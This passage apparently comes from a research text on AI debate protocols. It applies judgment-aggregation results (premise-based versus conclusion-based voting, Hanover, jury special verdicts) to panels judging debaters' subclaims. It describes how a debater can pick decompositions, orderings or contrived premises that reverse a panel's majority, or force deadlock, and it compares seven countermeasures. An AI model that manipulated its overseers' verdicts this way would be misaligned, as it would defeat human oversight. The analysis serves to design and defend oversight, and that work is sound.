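List's calculations showed that a reversed verdict can be correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how often each rule is right when a question has a correct answer. Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that the voters are independent of one another, that each has the same probability of being right about each premise, whether the premise is true or false, and that a voter's mistakes on one premise are unrelated to their mistakes on the other.

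Take three judges who are each right about a premise 70% of the time:

1. A majority is right about a given premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are. The probability is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.
2. If both premises are true, the premise-based rule gives the right answer only when both majorities are right, which has a probability of 0.784², or about 61%.
3. If only one premise is true, the rule goes wrong only when the panel accepts both. It must be right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.216, or about 17%. The rule is therefore right about 83% of the time.
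4. If neither is true, the panel must be wrong about both to reach the wrong answer. The probability of this is 0.216², so the rule is right about 95% of the time.
5. For a direct vote, start with one judge. If both premises are true, the judge accepts the conclusion with a probability of 0.7², or 0.49. If one is true, the judge correctly rejects it with a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.79. If neither is true, the figure is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. Applying the formula in step 1 to these probabilities gives the accuracy of the panel.

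| Premises that are true | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

The premise-based rule is better than the direct vote at recognizing a true conclusion but worse at rejecting a false one. Which rule is more accurate overall depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the two rules are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for the premise-based rule and 80.9% for the direct vote. The premise-based rule becomes more accurate once each premise is true more than about 51% of the time. With 11 judges and premises that are true half the time, the premise-based rule is right in about 92% of cases and the direct vote in 86%.

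Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based rule is usually more accurate than a direct vote on the conclusion. The direct vote tends to do better when the panel is small, the judges are not very competent and the premises are seldom true. Many of its successes are lucky, because a judge who wrongly rejects one premise and wrongly accepts the other still correctly rejects a conclusion that requires both.

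If the panel has to be right about both premises as well as the conclusion, the premise-based rule is always at least as good as a direct vote. Whenever most judges are right about both premises, most are also right about each one. In the example, the panel is right for the right reasons 61% of the time under the premise-based rule and 49% under a direct vote, whichever premises are true. This comparison matters most to people who want a group to know the answer rather than just happen to reach it. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method, and on that view a direct vote sometimes produces more knowledge.

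All these figures assume that nobody chose the premises based on how the judges would vote. Suppose instead that the supporter of a conclusion has five valid decompositions to choose from, foresees the votes on each, and picks any that passes. For simplicity, suppose also that the panel's mistakes on one decomposition are unrelated to its mistakes on the others, and that if the conclusion is false, each decomposition contains exactly one false premise. A true conclusion then passes 99% of the time instead of 61%, but a false one passes 60% of the time instead of 17%. Approval is therefore only 1.6 times as likely when the conclusion is true as when it is false, down from 3.6 times with a single fixed pair of premises.

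The mistakes would overlap in practice, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, the result means that the accuracy argument supports premises chosen without regard to the verdict, but gives little support to premises a debater chose in order to win.

### When there is no agreed truth

Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that some decisions have no independent right answer, because the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), the fuller version of their comparison, assumes from the start that there is a true answer. Estlund, who defends the view that democracy is valuable partly because it applies intelligence to political problems, notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers.

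If a value question has no correct answer, a judge can't be right about it 70% of the time, and the table above doesn't apply. If it has a correct answer but people can't agree how to check it, the table may apply, but nobody can establish the numbers to put in it. This uncertainty matters because, with three judges at 70%, which rule is more accurate depends on whether the proportion of true premises is above or below about 51%.

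Bovens and Rabinowicz resist the conclusion that only the procedure matters. People who lose a vote often accept its legitimacy but still think the group made a mistake, and they may appeal to the group's own goals rather than their private interests. This is a reason to keep talking about better and worse answers, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the judges' accuracy.

A designer who separates factual premises from value judgments can preserve part of the accuracy argument. Whether the triage system shortens the average wait by 20 minutes is a factual question, so the case for trusting a majority of competent, independent judges still fully applies to it. Whether 20 minutes is enough to matter is a value judgment, and the verdict depends on that too.

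Another argument for voting on premises applies even if the decision has no correct answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz report Pettit's view that citizens should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons for it, which is easier if the group has voted on those reasons. This argument for recording reasons is strongest when the recorded reasons are the ones people would want to dispute. A debater has a motive to choose reasons that will be accepted, which may not be the ones that matter most to the dispute.

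A panel still says yes more often when it votes separately on requirements that must all be met than when it votes directly on the conclusion. On a factual question, one can defend this as a way of missing fewer true conclusions. On a value question, it makes it easier for one side to win, and someone has to justify that on other grounds, such as whether it is worse to refuse a good system or to allow a bad one.

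### Overruling a panel that agrees

Nehring defends overruling a unanimous panel when its members share responsibility for a decision. He gives the example of an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One member thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just below the 10% at which the investment breaks even, so both would decline. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance of success and clearly favors investing.

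Nehring argues that two partners using their own money should decline. Reasonable people can disagree about probabilities, so the partners' disagreement doesn't prove that either is irrational, and people are entitled to make mistakes with their own money. He reaches a different conclusion if the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences then don't count in themselves, and their opinions matter only as information for a decision they must justify to someone else.

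The trustees' shared "no" gives no information beyond their estimates for the two events. That answer depends on who is pessimistic about which event. If one trustee thought both events 90% likely and the other thought both 10% likely, the averages would still be 50% and 50%, but one of them would be eager to invest. Nehring argues that who is pessimistic about which event shouldn't matter when the premises are independent, meaning that evidence about one has no bearing on the other. He admits that the result is odd, because a single trustee with either person's opinions should decline, while the two together should invest. One therefore has to treat the group as an agent with its own view.

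Three conditions limit how far Nehring's defence applies to AI debate. The judges must be responsible for the decision without having a personal stake in it, which may be true of an appointed panel but not of residents who will use the hospital. The group must also have agreed how the premises determine the outcome. Finally, the defence is strongest when the premises are independent. "C or X" and "C or not X" are not independent, because any evidence for C supports both. Together they entail C, but a debater who builds premises from the conclusion in this way can't use Nehring's main argument to justify letting those premises overrule a unanimous panel.

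Nehring's argument can't simply be added to the one from accuracy, because the two rest on different assumptions about the judges. Nehring assumes that the judges have finished deliberating and know one another's opinions, so their remaining disagreements don't come from different information. Bovens and Rabinowicz treat the judges as independent witnesses. A panel that has discussed the debate at length is closer to Nehring's assumption, while a panel whose members vote separately is closer to Bovens and Rabinowicz's, provided that the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

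Even when the premises are fixed, a decision rule can still overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose a template requires a system to meet at least three of five criteria. Nehring proves that any rule that decides each criterion separately will overrule a unanimous panel for some combination of opinions, unless one judge decides everything. The same holds for any template with four or more criteria that requires a system to meet more than one of them but not all.

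### What courts fix

Fixed decompositions have been used longest in law. In the contract and tort cases described earlier, legal doctrine fixes the elements, or the points a claim depends on. Neither side can add or remove an element in response to how the judges seem to be leaning. Earlier courts and legislatures settled the elements for a whole class of disputes, but lawyers can ask a higher court to revise them.

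Courts can extend this to juries. A jury giving a general verdict says only who wins, while a jury giving a special verdict answers written questions about the facts, and the judge applies the law to the answers. Rule 49 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows both, and also allows a general verdict with written questions. If the answers are consistent with one another but contradict the general verdict, the judge may enter judgment according to the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. Federal civil juries must normally be unanimous, so such a contradiction is more likely to come from confusion than from different majorities answering different questions.

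Where a jury need not be unanimous, fixed questions can produce the same reversals as on the triage panel. In California civil cases, nine of twelve jurors must agree on each answer, but they need not be the same nine, so a different three can dissent on each question. With two questions, a plaintiff can win even though six jurors each reject an element of the claim, and with four questions, even though all twelve do. Wisconsin prevents this by requiring the same five-sixths of the jurors to agree on every question needed for a claim, but that makes deadlock more likely. If half the jurors deny negligence and the other half deny only causation, they all think the defendant should win, but neither question gets enough "no" votes to decide it.

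The evidence on how separate questions affect deliberation is mostly indirect. The jury studies by Hastie and colleagues and by Kameda, described earlier, found some benefits from settling the parts of a case first. But they compared ways of organizing a discussion, so they don't show what a written form adds or what happens when one party has influenced the form's questions.

Fixed elements don't remove all choice from the parties in court either. A plaintiff injured by a product may have a claim for negligence, for breach of contract or under a stricter rule for defective goods, and each claim has its own list of elements. Lawyers also propose and dispute the wording of the questions that go to the jury, and the judge decides between them. A court can settle these disputes because its rulings on what the law requires bind the parties, even if they think the law is wrong. A designer who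 writes a template for a contested question has no comparable authority over people who reject its list of requirements.

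## Designs that limit the debaters' choice without fixing the decomposition

The seven designs below let the debaters propose subclaims but change the procedure around those proposals. They require neither a court's authority nor an advance list of premises and, unlike supermajority rules, they let a simple majority decide each vote. None of the debate experiments described earlier tested them on a panel that votes on debaters' subclaims, so the case for each rests on worked examples and on precedents from courts and single-judge debates.

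The test case is the original triage panel, after the supporter has proposed votes on P (the system shortens waiting enough to matter) and Q (its errors fall fairly). The system passes under the premise-based rule, although judges 2 and 3 reject it.

### Voting on the whole question as well

In the first design, the panel votes on P, Q and C, and the city publishes any conflict between the votes. Here both premises pass by 2 to 1 and C fails by 1 to 2, so the record shows that most of the panel does not want the system.

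This exposes the reversal but doesn't settle which result counts. The city would need a rule for that, as US federal courts have for juries whose written answers contradict their general verdict. If the city follows the vote on C, it has adopted the conclusion-based rule. If it follows the votes on the premises, the supporter has as much reason as before to propose those premises.

Leaving the conflict unresolved creates trouble later. Judge Ambro gives an example in his separate opinion in *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc* (Fuentes, 2015), a US appeals court decision. In *Miller v. Albright* (1998), majorities of the Supreme Court sided with Miller on each of four questions, but she lost because six justices thought, for differing reasons, that she should. Ambro complains that when a lower court later faced a similar challenge to another statute, it predicted how individual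 justices would vote instead of analysing the law. A hospital that read the triage panel's record would be in the same position.

The vote on C is also least reliable on the questions that most need debate, the ones too large for a judge to assess whole. Suppose judges asked directly about C give the answer implied by their own views of P and Q only 70% of the time. The triage panel would then reject C and reveal the conflict 62% of the time. But a panel of three judges who all accept both premises would also reject C 22% of the time, and the city would report a conflict that doesn't exist. If the judges can only guess about C, a conflict appears half the time, whatever they think of the premises.

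The city can get better information from the ballots on the premises. Only judge 1 voted for both P and Q, so only one judge in three accepts everything that C requires. This count doesn't require anyone to assess C, but it does require the same judges to rule on every premise. A debate that follows a single branch can't provide those rulings. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the judge rules on one subclaim at the end, so a panel in the judge's place would cast no ballots on the others.

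### Requiring two splits to agree

Each debater could instead submit its own decomposition, and the verdict would stand only if both decompositions gave the same answer. In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, both debaters presented arguments, but the rules didn't require those arguments to lead to the same result.

On the triage panel, the supporter submits P and Q, which gives a yes. The opponent submits two alternative grounds, "the city should allow the system, and its manual is clear" and "the city should allow the system, and its manual is not clear". Only judge 1 can accept either one, so both fail and the answer is no. The city gets no verdict, which at least prevents an approval that most of the judges oppose. An opponent who submits alternative grounds can always prevent such an approval, because any judge who accepts a ground for C also accepts C.

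A debater who expects to lose can cause a deadlock. Suppose two of three judges accept C. The opponent only has to find something those two disagree about, such as whether the manual is clear, and split C into "C and the manual is clear" and "C and the manual is not clear". Each part then gets one vote, so the opponent's split gives a no and the debate ends in deadlock. A supporter facing two judges who reject C can do the same with "C or the manual is clear" and "C or the manual is not clear". If splits may have only two parts, this tactic fails against a unanimous panel of three. If the losing debater is skilled, this design would therefore produce verdicts no more often than a rule requiring unanimity.

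Deadlock can arise even without contrived premises like the manual, which judges might refuse to vote on because it is irrelevant. Cariani and colleagues found several natural ways to describe the move from Bonn to Berlin, and two of them gave opposite answers.

The designer also can't deter deadlock by punishing both debaters, at least while the game is zero-sum. If a deadlock scores somewhere between a win and a loss, a debater who would otherwise lose gains by forcing one. If it counts as a loss for one side, that side has to win on both splits, while the other has to win on only one. The city has the same problem, because a hospital without a verdict will presumably go on without the system, which is what the opponent wants.

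### Drawing the order at random

If C is on the ballot and the sequential priority rule applies, the city could draw the order of the three votes by lot so that neither debater controls it. But two of the six possible orders lead to approval, so the system would have a one-in-three chance of being approved, even though no judge is unsure. Two cities with identical panels could reach opposite verdicts by chance, and a manufacturer that could apply three times would have a 70% chance of at least one approval.

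The debaters can still change the odds. Suppose a majority accepts each of the m premises that C requires, but not C itself. C then passes only if it comes last, which has a probability of 1/(m + 1). The supporter therefore wants as few premises as will produce the reversal, and the opponent wants more. The supporter still gains by proposing requirements, because with a random order C passes on an average of 12 of the 64 equally likely panels, compared with 10 in a direct vote.

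In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob randomly draws the subclaim that Alice must defend, which makes a wrong answer harder to hide. Choosing the order of votes at random doesn't help expose wrong answers. If the judges fill in all their ballots first, the city can work out the result of every order and see that four of the six lead to refusal. It could also order the votes by the size of each majority, as in the ranked agenda rule studied by Lang and colleagues, although the triage votes are tied and would need a tie-breaker.

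A judge can also manipulate the lottery by voting falsely. If judge 3 votes that the errors are unfair while believing they are fair, the majorities no longer conflict and every order leads to refusal of the system, which raises the chance of refusal from two thirds to certainty.

### Asking a third party for the split

The city could ask a third party with nothing to gain, such as an official or a separately trained model, to read the question and propose the premises. Unlike a designer writing a template, the third party can fit the premises to the case. Courts do something similar when a judge settles the wording of the questions for a jury. Automated fact-checkers do too, since the component that splits a text isn't rewarded based on the verdict.

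Having a third party propose the decomposition helps by removing the debater's search for a favourable split. If the third party proposes P and Q, the triage system still passes, as it did when the supporter proposed them. In the earlier example where two of three judges reject C, the risk of a reversal is 92% when a debater can choose from ten decompositions, and about 22% when a third party who knows nothing about the judges' views makes the choice.

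The debaters will want a say in the choice, since even a little influence can help them. If the supporter is allowed to strike out two proposals and can predict the votes, the risk rises from 22% to 53% on the same assumptions. A third-party model also needs to understand the question nearly as well as the debaters do, or it may leave out a requirement that both of them know is important. Its developers also need a way to reward it. They could reward it for premises whose verdict matches a direct vote on C, but that works only if the judges can assess C.

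### Voting on how to vote

Kornhauser and Sager would let the judges choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. They want judges to discuss the relative importance of outcome and reasons, how independent the issues are, how serious the consequences are, and how the choice affects the running of the court and the court hierarchy.

The judges in *Hanover* came close to holding such a metavote. A property developer had agreed to build a supermarket for the Wegmans chain. The owner of a nearby ShopRite challenged the developer's permits, and the developer sued, claiming the challenges were a sham to keep out a competitor. The main claim could go ahead only if the developer had standing (a right to sue under antitrust law) and the owner lacked the immunity that normally protects people who petition the government.

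| | Developer has standing | Owner lacks immunity | Suit should proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Fuentes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Ambro | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Greenberg | Yes | No | No |

Ambro treated the majority's view on standing as binding on him and voted to let the suit proceed, although under his own view he would have dismissed it. Fuentes endorsed this approach in a footnote. Greenberg objected that federal appeals courts normally count judges' views on the outcome, and that "two out of three is a majority". In *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, David Post remarks that the panel could be said to have adopted its voting method by 2 to 1.

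Ambro's best argument is that the developer shouldn't lose just because both issues reached the court together. If the rules had allowed a separate appeal on each issue, the developer would have won both appeals by 2 to 1, and nobody would have doubted either result. He therefore suggests voting by issue whenever each argument could have been a separate appeal. That test has no obvious counterpart in AI debate, where the subclaims don't exist until somebody proposes them.

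Ambro also answers scholars who fear that voting by issue encourages judges and litigants to pick and arrange issues dishonestly. He replies that professional norms do much to prevent this, but debaters trained only to win are not bound by such norms. The judges in *Hanover* also agreed on what the issues were, whereas debaters would dispute them.

A metavote on the triage panel could select either method. If the judges already know the tallies and care about the result, judges 2 and 3 will choose a direct vote on C, as Bonnefon's experiments suggest. In *Hanover*, Ambro was the only judge whose choice of method went against his own view of who should win. The city could hold the metavote before the debate, when the judges don't know how they will divide, but then they would have to choose without knowing what the issues are or whether they are independent.

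In *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, Nash objects that Kornhauser and Sager don't provide for disagreement among judges about the method, and that the factors Kornhauser and Sager list make such disagreement more likely. Nash prefers sharper distinctions that apply to cases on any subject, and a procedure for the disputes that remain.

Such a disagreement can reproduce the original problem in the choice of what to vote on. Suppose the triage judges agree to vote on the premises if and only if reasons matter more than the outcome in this case and the two subclaims are independent.

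| | Reasons matter more | Subclaims are independent | Vote on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes for and against | 2–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |

If the panel votes on the method directly, it chooses a direct vote on C and refuses the system. If it votes on the two factors, it chooses to vote on the premises and approves the system. A reader of CA3blog's *New opinion*, a post about *Hanover*, overstated the problem by arguing that any vote meant to solve the paradox will be subject to it, because the panel must first decide whether to vote on the method at all. An odd panel choosing between two methods in a single vote always gets an answer, and the paradox returns only if someone splits that vote into parts. A designer can stop the regress by requiring a single vote on the method, though this fixes one decision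 in advance.

With three or more candidate splits, a single vote may not produce a winner. On the committee choosing between Bonn and Berlin, each member would vote for the pair of premises that leads to his or her own plan, producing a three-way tie. Voting on the pairs two at a time could produce a cycle. Suppose member 1's second choice is to move only parliament, member 2's is to move only the government, and member 3's is to move both. Moving both then beats moving only parliament, which beats moving only the government, which beats moving both, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

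A vote on the split can also bind judges to criteria they reject. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, which Patricia thinks is better at the bistro and Lisa thinks is better at the rib restaurant. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is closer. The bistro wins a direct vote. If the friends first vote on the criterion, food beats convenience by 2 to 1, and the rib restaurant then wins on food by 2 to 1. Jane's opinion about the food decides the result, even though she thinks food is irrelevant to the choice.

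Kornhauser and Sager find it obvious that the friends should go to the bistro, because the friends are combining preferences, which they needn't justify. The answer is less obvious for judges, who are supposed to give reasons. But a triage judge who thinks patients' consent is decisive, and is outvoted on including it, would be in Jane's position, because that judge's votes on waiting times and fairness could get the system approved.

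### Committing without knowing the judges

A protocol could require the debaters to commit to a split before they learn who will judge. This would stop the supporter from looking for a statement that divides judges 2 and 3 in particular. The debate experiments described earlier didn't test this rule.

The result on the triage panel is the same if the supporter commits to P and Q. We should expect the supporter to do so, because proposing requirements never hurts a supporter, whoever the judges are.

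Keeping the panel secret also gives little protection if the debaters know the pool from which the judges are drawn. If the city draws three judges at random from the earlier panel of five, in which one judge accepts both premises, two accept only P and two accept only Q, there are ten possible panels. None would accept C in a direct vote, since at most one member supports it, but four would accept both P and Q by majority votes on each. A debater arguing for C who knows the pool but not the panel can therefore raise its chance of winning from zero to 40% by splitting C into P and Q. If the pool consists of a few well-known AI models, a debater could test its premises on every possible panel.

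This design keeps the debaters from adapting during the debate. If a judge asks about patients' consent halfway through, neither debater can add it to the ballot. Letting the debaters split P and Q further during the debate would restore some flexibility, but by then the judges may have revealed their views through their questions. The city could bring in a new panel for each round of splitting, but it would then lose the record of which judges accept all the premises.

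### Letting the opponent object

In the last design, the opponent may object to a split, and the judges decide by majority whether it is fair. Barnes and Christiano gave debaters a similar right, but a single judge decides. Li and colleagues let Bob defeat a split that is too sensitive to error, but he does so by calculation, without a ruling from the judge.

All three judges on the triage panel agree that C requires exactly P and Q, so the opponent can't call the split invalid. It can only warn them that voting on P and Q separately will lead them to approve a system most of them reject. Judges who don't know one another's views may not believe this. Judge 2 expects the panel to find the errors unfair, and judge 3 expects it to find the time saved trivial. Both therefore expect the split to lead to a refusal and see no need to object, and the panel approves the system.

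If the judges do know one another's views, judges 2 and 3 can uphold the objection, insist on a direct vote, and so refuse the system. But judges who decide whether a split is fair by looking at its result are in effect already voting on C. To avoid this, they need a standard that doesn't depend on the result, and such a standard is hard to find when the choice is between two natural descriptions of the same question.

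A ruling is more useful against contrived premises. The judges could require each premise to bear on the question in its own right, and reject "the city should allow the system or its manual is clear" regardless of whom it helps. Failed objections must carry a penalty, or the opponent will object to every split. A contrived premise can still pass if it sounds natural, as "prices will rise while GDP grows" does at the central bank.

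### The seven designs compared

The results below are for the original triage panel, when the supporter proposes P and Q and the judges vote honestly on them.

| Design | Result for the triage system | What it blocks | Main cost | How it can still fail | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on C too and report conflicts | Premises pass, C fails, and the city must choose | Hidden reversals | A contradictory record | Judges can't assess C | Jury verdicts with written questions |
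| Two splits must agree | No verdict | Reversals that rely on one debater's split | Frequent deadlock | A losing debater forces a deadlock | Two-sided arguments in Barnes and colleagues' experiments, where agreement was untested |
| Random order | One-in-three chance of approval | Choosing the order | Identical cases end differently | Debaters still choose the premises | Random draws in debate protocols, but untested for the order of a panel's votes |
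| Third party proposes the split | Approved, if it also picks P and Q | Searching for a favourable split | The city needs a capable neutral party | Accidental reversals, or debaters who influence the choice | Jury questions and automated fact-checkers |
| Panel votes on the method or the split | Refused, if judges know the tallies and vote for the result they want | Debaters' control of the method | An extra dispute before the verdict | The dilemma returns in the reasons for the method | *Hanover* |
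| Commitment without knowing the judges | Approved | Premises aimed at particular judges | Debaters can't adapt | Requirements still favour the supporter, and the pool may be predictable | Untested in the debate experiments described earlier |
| Opponent objects and judges rule | Approved, if judges don't know one another's views | Obviously contrived premises | Extra rulings and tactical objections | Judges rule according to the result they want | Objections in Barnes and Christiano's debates, with one judge |
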